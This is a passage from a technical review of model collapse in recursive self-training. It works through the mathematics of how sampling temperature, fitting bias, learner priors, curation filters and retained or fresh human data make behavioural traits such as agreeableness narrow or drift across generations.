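$$E \approx m^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More data from the same model shrinks the first term but not the second, which is roughly the total share of the missing items. With $\beta=1.5$ and a generator that learned from a million examples, the cut falls near rank 10,000 and the error levels off at around 1%, ignoring constant factors.

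For a longer chain, Dohmatob and colleagues add the second term once per generation, so the error grows linearly. This growth must eventually stop, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The extinction results above also imply that growth is slower than linear from the start. An item that survives the first sample tends to have several copies, so later generations lose less. For $\beta=1.5$ and perfect copying, ten generations would lose about 1.8 times as much probability in total as one generation.

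If the items lost from the tail together held 1% of the probability and the rest kept their proportions, the rate of any behaviour would change by at most one percentage point.

Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted levelling-off when they repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on its own continuations of Wikipedia text. But they truncated the sampling and used a temperature of 0.9, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from finite samples.

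### Sharpened sampling

In all the calculations about perfect copying, the expected rate stays constant because the sampler draws outputs with exactly the model's own probabilities. Temperature changes that. Suppose that a behaviour depends on one token, such as "yes" or "no", and that the next model learns the sampled rate perfectly. The log-odds of the behaviour, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Leaving sampling error aside, each generation multiplies them by $1/T$:

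$$\log\frac{P_{k+1}}{1-P_{k+1}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k}$$

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, derive the general form of this rule for any number of categories.

A temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25 each generation, or by about 9.3 over ten generations. A 60% majority becomes 62% after one generation, 78% after five and 98% after ten. A study of political bias in GPT-2, an early language model, used greedy decoding, which would take the same majority to 100% in one generation. A behaviour that starts at 2% falls to about 0.05% in three generations, when a sample of 1,000 outputs would probably contain no example of it. Without sharpening, the behaviour took 58 generations to disappear in the median run.

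This is contraction, because the model's answers become less varied. It also moves the average in the same direction in every run, so an observer could easily mistake it for a push towards the majority view. The movement stops when every answer is the same.

Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At 1.25, a behaviour that starts at 2% reaches about 40% after ten generations, whatever the behaviour is. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that a loop with any temperature other than 1 degenerates unless enough outside data enters at each step. Without that data, the model collapses onto a few outputs at temperatures below 1 and approaches equal probabilities over many outputs at temperatures above 1. Their loop keeps all its earlier data, which slows the degeneration but does not prevent it.

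Sharpening favours the most likely individual outputs, which may not belong to the most common category. Suppose a model agrees with the user 60% of the time, using six wordings with a probability of 10% each, and disagrees 40% of the time, always with the same sentence. If we apply a temperature of 0.8 to whole answers, disagreement rises to 49% after one generation and to nearly 100% after ten. With token-by-token sampling, agreement comes to dominate instead if the first token determines whether the answer will agree. Whether agreement rises or falls therefore depends on how the model phrases its answers, and a researcher cannot predict it from the starting rate alone.

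An experiment on a real language model supports the idea that unsharpened sampling is neutral. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that when a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change to its weights is zero. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 questions and train on its own answers for five rounds. Although the temperature was 1, the entropy of its answers (a measure of how varied its token choices are) fell by 60% over four rounds.

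Sumit and colleagues traced most of the fall in entropy to training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer. The rest came from truncation. Their sampler kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so whenever one token alone had at least 95%, the sampler always chose it. That happened at 73% of steps before training and 90% after five rounds. When they removed both features, entropy stayed flat, though they ran this version only once. A loop can therefore sharpen quickly at settings that look neutral, and a report that gives only the temperature omits much of what determines the result.

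### Why a rate cannot separate narrowing from movement

Unlike a bell curve, with its separate centre and spread, a behaviour that is present or absent has only one number. If we score it as 1 or 0, the mean is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. When the rate rises from 60% to 98%, the variance must fall from 0.24 to about 0.02, whatever caused the rise. Reporting the variance as well as the rate adds no information. (Skewed continuous scores have a milder version of this problem, because losing one tail moves their average.)

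A filter can produce the same figures as sharpening. Suppose sampling is exact, but the filter keeps every output with the behaviour and only five in seven of the others. The odds of the behaviour then rise by a factor of 1.4 each generation.

| Generation | Temperature 0.8, from 60% | Filter, from 60% | Temperature 0.8, from 40% | Filter, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
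| 5 | 78% | 89% | 22% | 78% |
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 95% |

Starting from 60%, both loops end at 98% with the same variance. But only the filter favours the behaviour itself. In runs that start from 40%, the filter still raises the rate, while the low temperature nearly eliminates the behaviour. If an experiment starts only from a model that shows the behaviour more than half the time, and reports only how often the behaviour appears, readers cannot tell from the end results which loop produced them.

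Using more categories helps, because the share of one no longer fixes the variety among the others, but the categories have to be fine enough. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) ran a loop on pictures of clothing, mixing fresh real examples with generated ones, some of them deliberately perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Perturbed images of other items had crossed into the category, while typical bags had moved away from its core. A steady refusal rate could likewise hide a change in what the model refuses or how it refuses.

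## Mathematical models: what gives drift a constant direction

If a trait rises in run after run, something other than sampling error must be causing it. The fitting procedure may make the same error every time, some habits may be easier for the model to learn than others, or a filter may keep some kinds of output more often. These effects differ in strength and, more importantly for the claim that drift is unlimited, in what stops them.

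### A fitting error that repeats

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* treats the training loop as a random walk, in which a number describing the model, such as its mean score, takes one step per generation. The sample size determines how large the random steps are. If the fitting procedure is biased, it also adds the same shift, in the same direction, to every step.

Write $b$ for the push per generation and $s$ for the typical size of the random part. After $k$ generations the walk has moved by about

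$$kb \pm s\sqrt{k}$$

The pushes add up in full, while the random steps partly cancel. The two contributions are equal when

$$k = \left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2$$

Suppose the spread stays at $\sigma$, each generation draws 100 outputs, so that $s=0.1\sigma$, and the bias is a tenth of that, $b=0.01\sigma$. After ten generations, the bias has contributed $0.1\sigma$ and the noise typically three times as much. About 62% of runs are then above their starting point, which is hard to distinguish from 50% without many runs. After 100 generations, the bias and the noise have each contributed one $\sigma$, and 84% of runs are above their starting point. After 400 generations, 98% are.

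Collecting more outputs does not slow this kind of drift. With 10,000 outputs per generation, $s$ falls to $0.01\sigma$ and the push matches the noise after a single generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* points out that if the bias is the same at every sample size, no schedule of increasing sample sizes can prevent collapse.

Most of its analysis concerns biases that fade as samples grow. With unbiased fitting, the walk stays close to its start permanently if the first sample is large enough and later samples grow slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number. If the bias is about as large as the sampling noise, samples must grow faster than the square of the generation number. The sample at generation 100 must then be more than 10,000 times the size of the first, compared with somewhat over 100 times for unbiased fitting.

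One of the paper's simulations compares two ways of estimating a mean from 200 draws. One averages only 100 of the draws and is unbiased. The other averages all 200 and then adds about 0.07 standard deviations. Both have the same expected squared error in a single generation. Over 100 generations, however, the formula gives a typical displacement in each dimension of one standard deviation for the unbiased method and seven for the biased one. The biased method did move away faster in 10,000 repetitions of the simulation. Knowing how accurately one generation reproduces the last is therefore not enough to predict how far a long loop will drift.

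A parameter estimate can be biased without shifting behaviour in one direction. The paper's example of a standard method that errs in one direction is maximum-likelihood fitting of an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times. With 100 observations, it overestimates the rate of events by about 1% on average. But the same fit gives an unbiased estimate of the average waiting time, which is one divided by the rate. Evidence of directed drift therefore has to come from the behavioural score itself.

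Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose selecting outputs so that each new estimate moves back towards one based on trusted samples. Their guarantee covers only cases where the fitting is unbiased. If a filter removed 5% of the displacement in each generation while a bias added $0.01\sigma$, the centre would settle about $0.2\sigma$ from its correct position.

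### What the learner already favours

Cognitive scientists studied chains of learners long before anyone trained language models on their own text. They wanted to explain why human languages share so many features, and one suggestion was that languages change as each generation learns from the last. In such a chain, a process called iterated learning, each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced the data, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner.

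In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner has a prior, $P(h)$, which gives every hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. After seeing data $d$, it has a posterior, $P(h\mid d)$, proportional to $P(d\mid h)P(h)$. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The prior can reflect any influence on learning, including earlier data and limits on memory.

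Suppose first that each learner picks a hypothesis at random with its posterior probability. The chain then converges to the prior. To see why the prior is a resting point, assume that one learner's hypothesis already follows it. The data it produces then have the overall probabilities $P(d)$ that the next learner expects, and the next learner's hypothesis has probability

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

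The prior acts on every learner, while the starting data affect only the early ones. The amount of data each learner sees changes how fast the learners drift, but not where they end up.

The result holds only if all learners share the same prior and know how the data are generated, and if the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. The earlier models of perfect copying don't meet the last condition, so where their chains end depends on where they start.

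A simplified version of an example from Griffiths and Kalish illustrates how fast drift can happen. Suppose a model either agrees with users by default or challenges them by default, and the prior probability of agreement is 60%. Each model learns from one example produced by the previous model, and one example in ten shows the opposite habit. If the chain starts with a model that challenges users, the probability of agreement is 22% after one generation, 54% after five and 59% after ten, approaching 60%. An observer would see directed drift that slows down and stops. Individual chains keep switching between the two habits, but the share of chains with each habit no longer changes.

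Learners that always pick the most probable hypothesis behave differently. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome then depends on the amount and quality of the data as well as the prior. In the same example, agreement has these long-run probabilities:

| What each learner sees | Learner samples from its posterior | Learner picks the most probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| One example, 10% misleading | 60% | 50% |
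| Two examples, 10% misleading | 60% | 95% |
| One example, 45% misleading | 60% | 100% |

With one fairly reliable example, the learner that picks the most probable habit follows the example, and the prior has no effect. With two examples, the prior decides whenever they conflict, and the learner always picks agreement. A prior of 51% for agreement would give the same 95%. When the evidence is too weak to overcome the prior, the learner ignores it and agreement takes over completely. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded more generally, in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, that transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universal features.

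Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume learners that share a prior and pick the most probable hypothesis, and argue that after enough generations the chain settles on a peak of the prior. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, it settles on a peak among the rest. They call this amplification inevitable, but the table's first row is a counterexample, since a learner there follows its evidence and the chain never settles. Their result is better read as describing loops in which the prior has some influence in every generation.

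Much of Ren and colleagues' evidence comes from models that learn from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models inferred which objects turn on a light, then wrote new examples for the next round. The researchers planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen afterwards. The rule that the screen is off became more probable over the rounds, and its probability rose faster when the hint was stronger. When the examples gave only weak evidence against the rule, its probability came close to certainty at five of the six hint strengths.

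In another experiment, a model wrote successive batches of 20 acronyms, each after seeing its previous batch. Language models tend to prefer common words. When common words made up 10% of the first batch, their share rose to 44%, and when they made up 20% to 50%, it rose to between 93% and 98%. A filter that passed only uncommon acronyms to the next round kept the final share of common words between 22% and 50%. Sharpening of the majority category cannot explain the rise, because common words gained even when they began as a small minority, but sharpening of individual outputs still might.

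Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges. Their "prior" is a loose name for several tendencies. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which tests the theory by fine-tuning, lists preferences for frequent items, simple patterns and text that fits its immediate context. It argues that giving each generation more text (it used 50,000 passages) slows the amplification of these biases but does not stop it.

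The theory assumes that every learner starts from the same prior. This matches restarted training, with the initial model's habits as the prior, so the theory predicts that an unusual trait planted in the first generation will tend to fade. If a Bayesian learner instead carried its posterior forward and kept updating it on data drawn from its own beliefs, those beliefs would not shift in any direction on average. The learner would become certain of one hypothesis, and its probability of settling on any given hypothesis would equal that hypothesis's prior probability.

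Whichever rule the learners follow, the prior determines both the direction of drift and its end point. A model can end up with an exaggerated form of a habit it already found easy to learn, but nothing in this mechanism makes it drift further.

### Longer answers under preference training

Ren and colleagues also ran a loop that changes a model's weights, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In each round, Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The updated model wrote the answers for the next round.

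The DPO model's answers grew longer during training. They ended up much longer than those of the starting model and those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the answers. GPT-4 also judged the DPO model's answers better than the starting model's more and more often. When Ren and colleagues told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high, but a stronger demand for brevity made the answers markedly less helpful.

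They present the growth in length as amplification of a bias that the model already had. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the ranking model may have favoured long answers, and its selections would then lengthen the answers even if the model being trained had no preference for length. Changing the ranking model's instructions slowed the growth, which shows that the choice of answers had a large influence.

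### Selection for preferred outputs

Image generators offer a familiar example of selection. Midjourney shows its users four pictures for each request, and the ones that users choose to enlarge have gone into a public data set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop that trains only on such choices. In each generation the model produces $K$ outputs, and someone keeps one of them with probability

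$$\Pr(\text{keep } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward, a number measuring how much the chooser likes output $x$. The next model reproduces the distribution of kept outputs, and the process repeats. Training never uses the rewards themselves or the rejected outputs.

When $K$ is large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues note that the resulting distribution equals the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for departing from the initial model. Each extra round therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty.

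Let $r_*$ be the highest reward among outputs that the first model can produce. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\!\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\!\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

In each round, the average of $e^r$ rises by an amount at least proportional to the variance of $e^r$, so selection works faster when the outputs differ more in how much people like them. The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the total gain is finite. The variances therefore have a finite sum and shrink to zero, while the average rises to $e^{r_*}$.

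The filter in the earlier table, which multiplied the odds of a behaviour by 1.4, applies this rule to two categories. When 50% of outputs show the behaviour, one round adds 8 percentage points. At 90% it adds fewer than 3, and at 99% about 0.3, because hardly any outputs without the behaviour are left to reject.

If the first model has some probability of producing outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to only those outputs, in their original relative proportions. Directed drift and contraction therefore have the same cause here.

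The theorem assumes a fixed preference, a highest reward that the first model can at least approach, perfect learning from unlimited samples, and no older data in the training set. Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model, which alters where the loop can settle. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) find in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when several models train on one another's outputs, selecting for human preferences can make a model fit those preferences less well.

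In theory, the limit $r_*$ excludes very little. It restricts the loop to outputs that were possible from the start, but a language model sampled without truncation gives almost any text some tiny probability. Finite samples restrict the loop much more. Choosing between $K$ candidates can make an output at most $K$ times as likely per round, so with two candidates, a behaviour found in one output in a thousand needs at least ten rounds to become universal. A behaviour with a probability of $10^{-30}$ would need about 100 rounds, and would almost certainly never appear in a sample in the first place.

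Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In every round the model produced 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. The researchers then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classes' shares of the images became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves, which suggests that the reward, rather than chance, drove the change.

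### When narrowing uses up the push

The curation theorem suggests a general way in which contraction limits drift: selection needs differences between outputs, and a narrowing model has fewer of them. Suppose that each generation moves the centre by 0.1 of the current spread, and that the spread shrinks by 1% per generation. The total movement is

$$0.1\sigma\left(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{0.1\sigma}{0.01} = 10\sigma$$

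The centre can move at most ten initial standard deviations. In general, the limit is the push divided by the rate of shrinkage. A shrinkage rate of one per cent is realistic for sampling error with 100 outputs per generation, at least when a bell curve is fitted by maximum likelihood.

In the agreeableness example, where scores start at 50 with a spread of 15, ten standard deviations would be 150 points, but the scale has only 50 points above the starting centre. By this formula, the centre would reach the top after about 40 generations. Narrowing therefore limits drift substantially only if it is fast compared with the push.

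| Push of 0.1 times the current spread | Moved after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread does not shrink | 1.0σ | 10σ | 100σ | None |
| Spread shrinks 1% per generation | 0.96σ | 6.3σ | 10σ | 10σ |
| Spread shrinks 10% per generation | 0.65σ | 1.0σ | 1.0σ | 1σ |

Over ten generations, a push that continues forever and one that runs out after $10\sigma$ move a trait by almost the same amount. A steady rise in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence about where the rise would end. Measuring the spread helps because it shows how much variation remains for selection to act on.

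Filtering itself also narrows the outputs. Suppose that each round discards the least agreeable 5% of answers and fits a new bell curve to the rest. In the first round, the centre rises by $0.11\sigma$ and the spread falls by 10%. Later steps shrink with the spread, so the centre moves only about $1.1\sigma$ in total, or 16 points in the example. Discarding the lower half each time narrows the outputs even faster but moves the centre further, by about $2\sigma$, because the first few steps are so large.

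Some forms of selection don't use up variation in this way. If scores follow a bell curve with infinite tails and the reward rises linearly with the score, choosing among many candidates shifts the whole curve by the same distance in every round and leaves its width unchanged. The curation theorem does not apply here because the reward has no maximum. The drift never ends, but only because an infinite tail always contains higher scores to select. Finite samples and scores with a maximum have no such tail.

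A loop needs fresh variation to sustain a push that depends on spread. This variation can come from a sampling temperature above 1, new kinds of prompt, or a model that gives some probability to outputs missing from its training data. Even a little is enough in principle. If a loop loses 10% of its spread in each generation but regains $0.02\sigma$, the spread settles at $0.2\sigma$, and selection keeps moving the centre by $0.02\sigma$ per generation. A trait can also grow stronger without the outputs narrowing. Roe and colleagues found that in their continued preference training, the models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew stronger.

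A push can also be independent of the spread. The constant fitting bias, for example, moves the centre by $b$ even when all the outputs are identical. An extra cue in a teacher model's prompt could do the same, as could preference training that always contrasts the latest model with the initial one. Such training compares two models rather than one model's outputs with each other, and the contrast grows as the models move apart.

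## Mathematical models: what real and accumulated data change

The two standard remedies for model collapse are keeping the old data and adding new human data in every generation. Researchers usually judge them by whether a model's error stays bounded, which doesn't establish whether they stop narrowing, movement or both. In the bell-curve model, they limit both as long as sampling error is the only cause. They are much less effective against a steady push in one direction, and they do nothing about bias in the human data.

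### Keeping all the data

Suppose that people supply the first batch of $n$ scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each model then adds a batch of $n$ with the same spread. Under accumulation, the model of generation $g$ takes its mean from all $g$ batches. The older $g-1$ batches average $M_{g-1}$, because the previous model took its mean from them. The newest batch averages $M_{g-1}$ plus a sampling error $\varepsilon_g$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Hence

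$$M_g = \frac{(g-1)M_{g-1} + (M_{g-1}+\varepsilon_g)}{g} = M_{g-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_g}{g}$$

The newest batch makes up only one part in $g$ of the data, so its error counts for only one part in $g$. The step has variance $\sigma^2/(ng^2)$, and the total stays bounded:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(M_k-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{1}{g^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

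The mean squared displacement under replacement is $k\sigma^2/n$ if the spread is held at $\sigma$. With $n=100$, the root-mean-square displacement under accumulation never exceeds $0.13\sigma$, about two points in the agreeableness example. Most of that displacement comes from sampling error in the original human batch, before any self-training.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved a bound of this kind for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same factor applies to a large family of statistical models when batches are large. However long the loop runs, the final estimate is as accurate as one made from about 61% of the original human data.

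Accumulating data also keeps a regression model from drifting without limit. Ott analyses a version in which each generation receives new inputs, the current model answers them with random noise of a fixed size, and the next model learns from those answers alone. Because the noise never shrinks, the answers cannot narrow until the model stops changing. Ott proves that with three or more coefficients, the model's distance from its starting point grows without limit in almost every run, which is a stronger result than divergence on average. With ten coefficients and 111 examples per generation, the expected squared error reaches ten times the noise variance after 100 generations. If the loop keeps all its data, the error levels off at about 0.16 times the noise variance.

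Accumulation limits drift partly because the loop keeps its old data, and not only because later models train on more. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a loop that discards all old data but generates $gn$ new examples in generation $g$, so its training sets are as large as under accumulation. The variance of each step is then $\sigma^2/(gn)$, and the total variance grows like the logarithm of the number of generations. With $n=100$ and the spread held at $\sigma$, the typical displacement after 10,000 generations is $10\sigma$ under plain replacement, $0.31\sigma$ with these growing samples and $0.13\sigma$ under accumulation.

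They found the same order when they trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The stories, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stood in for real data. Loss on held-out stories rose under replacement, rose more slowly with larger generated sets, and stayed level or fell under accumulation.

Accumulation also stops most of the narrowing. Kazdan and colleagues let each model estimate the variance as well as the mean, and found the exact long-run values:

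$$\mathbb{E}[S_k^2] \to \sigma^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(M_k-\mu)^2\right] \to \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

With $n=100$, the outputs keep 98.4% of their variance and the centre typically ends up $0.13\sigma$ from $\mu$. Even with $n=10$, they keep 84%. The expected variance and the expected squared distance of the centre from $\mu$ again add up to $\sigma^2$, but the distance term makes up far less of that total than under replacement.

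The same arithmetic applies to a behaviour that each output either shows or does not. If it appears in 2% of outputs and each batch has 1,000 outputs, its rate under accumulation typically stays within about 0.6 percentage points of 2% indefinitely, and it cannot vanish from the data if the original batch contained at least one example. Under replacement, two thirds of runs would have lost it by generation 100.

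A trained network may still fail to reproduce what is in its data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces. Under replacement, they eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, even though the original photographs were still in the training set. A bound on the variance does not rule out this kind of tail loss.

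Accumulating data helps less if each model trains on only a fixed-size random subset of it. In experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, test loss usually levelled off in this case, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. Dey and Donoho also saw an apparent plateau in simulations but could not tell whether it was a true limit. For a mean with a fixed spread, extending the calculation above to this case gives a limiting mean squared error of about $2.9\sigma^2/n$, which is a root-mean-square error of about $0.17\sigma$ when $n=100$.

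### Discarding old data but drawing larger samples

A developer who discards old data could try to compensate by generating more outputs each time. Let $n_k$ be the sample size in generation $k$. Ott proves that under replacement, with the unbiased variance estimate, the outcome depends on one sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n_k}$$

If the sum is infinite, the variance goes to zero in almost every run, but it need not vanish if the sum is finite. Ott summarises this by saying that the number of samples must grow faster than linearly, which is almost exact. A number of samples proportional to $k^2$ is enough, but one proportional to $k\ln k$ is not, even though it grows slightly faster than linearly.

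This corrects the claim in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, by Alemohammad and colleagues, that the variance vanishes however fast the samples grow. They also took the growing expected Wasserstein distance as evidence of collapse, but the distance itself settles in almost every run, whether or not the sum is finite. The centre stops moving either because the samples grow fast enough to make the sampling errors sufficiently small or, when they grow too slowly, because the spread vanishes.

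A loop that discards its old data can hold the centre as close to $\mu$ as accumulation does, but its samples must grow quickly. If accumulation adds 100 new outputs per generation, the discarding loop needs $100k^2$ outputs in generation $k$, which is 10,000 in the tenth generation and a million in the hundredth.

### Adding human data in every generation

Accumulation alone leaves the centre wherever the early sampling errors put it. New human data can bring it back. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse a loop that keeps everything and adds a mixture of human and generated samples each time, without recording which are which. Let $r_t$ be the human share of the new batch in round $t$ and $w_t$ the fraction of the whole pool that this batch makes up. The fitted curve converges to the human one if and only if

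$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t = \infty$$

Either the mean and the variance both recover, or neither does. With batches of constant size, $w_t$ falls roughly as $1/t$, so any constant share of human data satisfies the condition, as does a share that shrinks like $1/\ln t$. If the share shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the condition fails and the error levels off above zero.

Recovery can be extremely slow when most of each new batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the squared error in the mean falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as it would with purely human data. With 90% generated data, the pool has to grow 32-fold to halve the squared error, and with 99% it has to grow by a factor of about $10^{15}$. The error can also rise before it falls. In an example that starts with 20 human samples and adds ten samples per round, 90% of them generated, the squared error first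 rises by 25%. A short experiment could therefore end while the model is still moving away from the human data, even if it would eventually return to them.

The ICML paper, *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It also mixes real data into each generation, but proves that gradually reducing the fraction inevitably fails in the long run. The two results are compatible if the loop in the ICML paper discards its older data, because a shrinking share does fail under replacement. Suppose each generation trains on $n$ new samples, of which $m$ on average are human and the rest come from the previous model. The human samples pull the centre back towards $\mu$, while sampling error keeps pushing it away. With the divide-by-$n$ estimate and a small human share, the two balance at about

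$$\mathbb{E}\left[(M_k-\mu)^2\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{1+2m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_k^2] \approx \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+2m}\right)$$

Ten human examples per generation typically keep the centre within $0.22\sigma$ of $\mu$ and preserve about 95% of the variance. A single example typically keeps it within $0.58\sigma$ and preserves two thirds. If $m$ falls towards zero, however slowly, the variance disappears and the displacement returns to a full $\sigma$. Under accumulation, sampling errors shrink as the pool grows, so even a weakening pull from the human data can correct them. With a fixed sample size, a human share that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ is therefore enough under accumulation but not under replacement, where the errors stay the same size.

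The ICML paper also proves, for bell curves, that a constant share of real data is always better than a decaying one with the same total. The formula suggests why. Ten human examples per generation give a squared displacement of about $0.05\sigma^2$ throughout. If a developer uses 19 per generation in the first half of the run and one in the second, the squared displacement is $0.03\sigma^2$ at first but later rises to $0.33\sigma^2$.

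Labels that identify the human data help further. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) combines fresh real data with generated data in each round and gives each set its own weight. When the two sets are equally large, the best weight is related to the golden ratio. For estimating a mean when the spread is fixed, the best weight on the real data is about 62%, and the long-run squared error is then about 62% of the error from using only the newest real batch. Including the generated data reduces the error because they carry information from earlier real batches that the loop has discarded.

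### A steady push against the human data

In all these results the generated data have no bias of their own. Suppose instead that something in the loop moves each generated batch by $0.1\sigma$ in the same direction. Under accumulation, the newest batch is still only one part in $g$ of the pool, so the centre moves by $0.1\sigma/g$. These steps add up to infinity, although very slowly. Leaving out sampling error, the centre moves as follows:

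| Data rule, with a push of 0.1σ on each generated batch | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, no human data | 1.0σ | 10σ | 1,000σ | None |
| Replacement, 1% human data | 0.95σ | 6.3σ | 9.9σ | 9.9σ |
| Replacement, 10% human data | 0.59σ | 0.90σ | 0.90σ | 0.90σ |
| Accumulation, no new human data | 0.20σ | 0.42σ | 0.88σ | None |
| Accumulation, 10% human data in each new batch | 0.17σ | 0.31σ | 0.53σ | 0.90σ |

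With a constant push and a constant human share $r$, the centre drifts at most $(1-r)/r$ times the push from $\mu$, whichever data rule applies. It stops where the pull of the human data matches the push. This limit can be large, and the centre does not return to $\mu$ while the push lasts. Accumulation without new human data sets no limit on drift in this model, but over any realistic number of generations the centre moves less than it would under replacement with 10% human data.

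Kazdan and colleagues prove a similar result for the spread, using a method that places a small bump of fixed width on every data point. This makes the outputs slightly more varied than the data each time, so the spread grows without limit even when data accumulate, though very slowly. The growth stops if the bumps narrow fast enough as data accumulate.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which fresh data limit the drift. Diffusion models generate samples by gradually removing noise, and here the sampler stops slightly early, so every generation makes the same kind of error. In simulations with 10%, 50% or 90% fresh data and no other errors, the model settled at a fixed distance from the data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) reports more generally that a loss of performance persists unless the share of training data that comes from a different distribution than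 the real data shrinks to zero, and that simply reweighting the data cannot generally remove the loss.

Human data can even prolong drift caused by selection, because they keep the outputs varied and leave the filter more variation to select from. If the filter treats human and generated text alike, it will also favour agreeable human examples. The human data then anchor the loop to the average agreeableness of the human text that passes the filter, which is higher than $\mu$.

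Even without a filter, $\mu$ is the average of the human data, which may not be neutral or what the developer wants. Suppose the human text averages 60 for agreeableness and a developer has tuned a model down to 50. The developer then runs a loop under replacement, with human text making up 10% of the data in each generation. Apart from sampling error, the score in every run will rise to about 56.5 in ten generations and then approach 60. This is directed drift, caused by the same human data that prevents collapse. In the GPT-2 study of political bias, retaining real data prevented collapse, but the bias still grew.

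## What a claim of drift without limit requires

A claim that behaviour drifts "without limit" may refer to the average over many runs, every single run, the score itself, or some quantity behind the score that has no maximum. The loops described so far drift without limit in some of these senses but not in others.

### Growth on average and growth in every run

The bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues concerns growth on average, in a loop where almost every single run comes to rest.

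The claim that drift grows without limit in every run is stronger, but still ambiguous. It could mean that a run eventually exceeds any given distance from its starting point but keeps coming back, as a random walk with steps of constant size does, or that it moves away for good, as it does under a steady push.

Whether drift has a limit also depends on the number of traits. When a walk has three or more independent dimensions, its total distance from the start grows to infinity in almost every run, much as in Ott's result for regression models with three or more coefficients. Each dimension alone still keeps returning to zero, so a model could move ever further from its original behaviour overall while its sycophancy, or any other single trait, kept returning to its original level.

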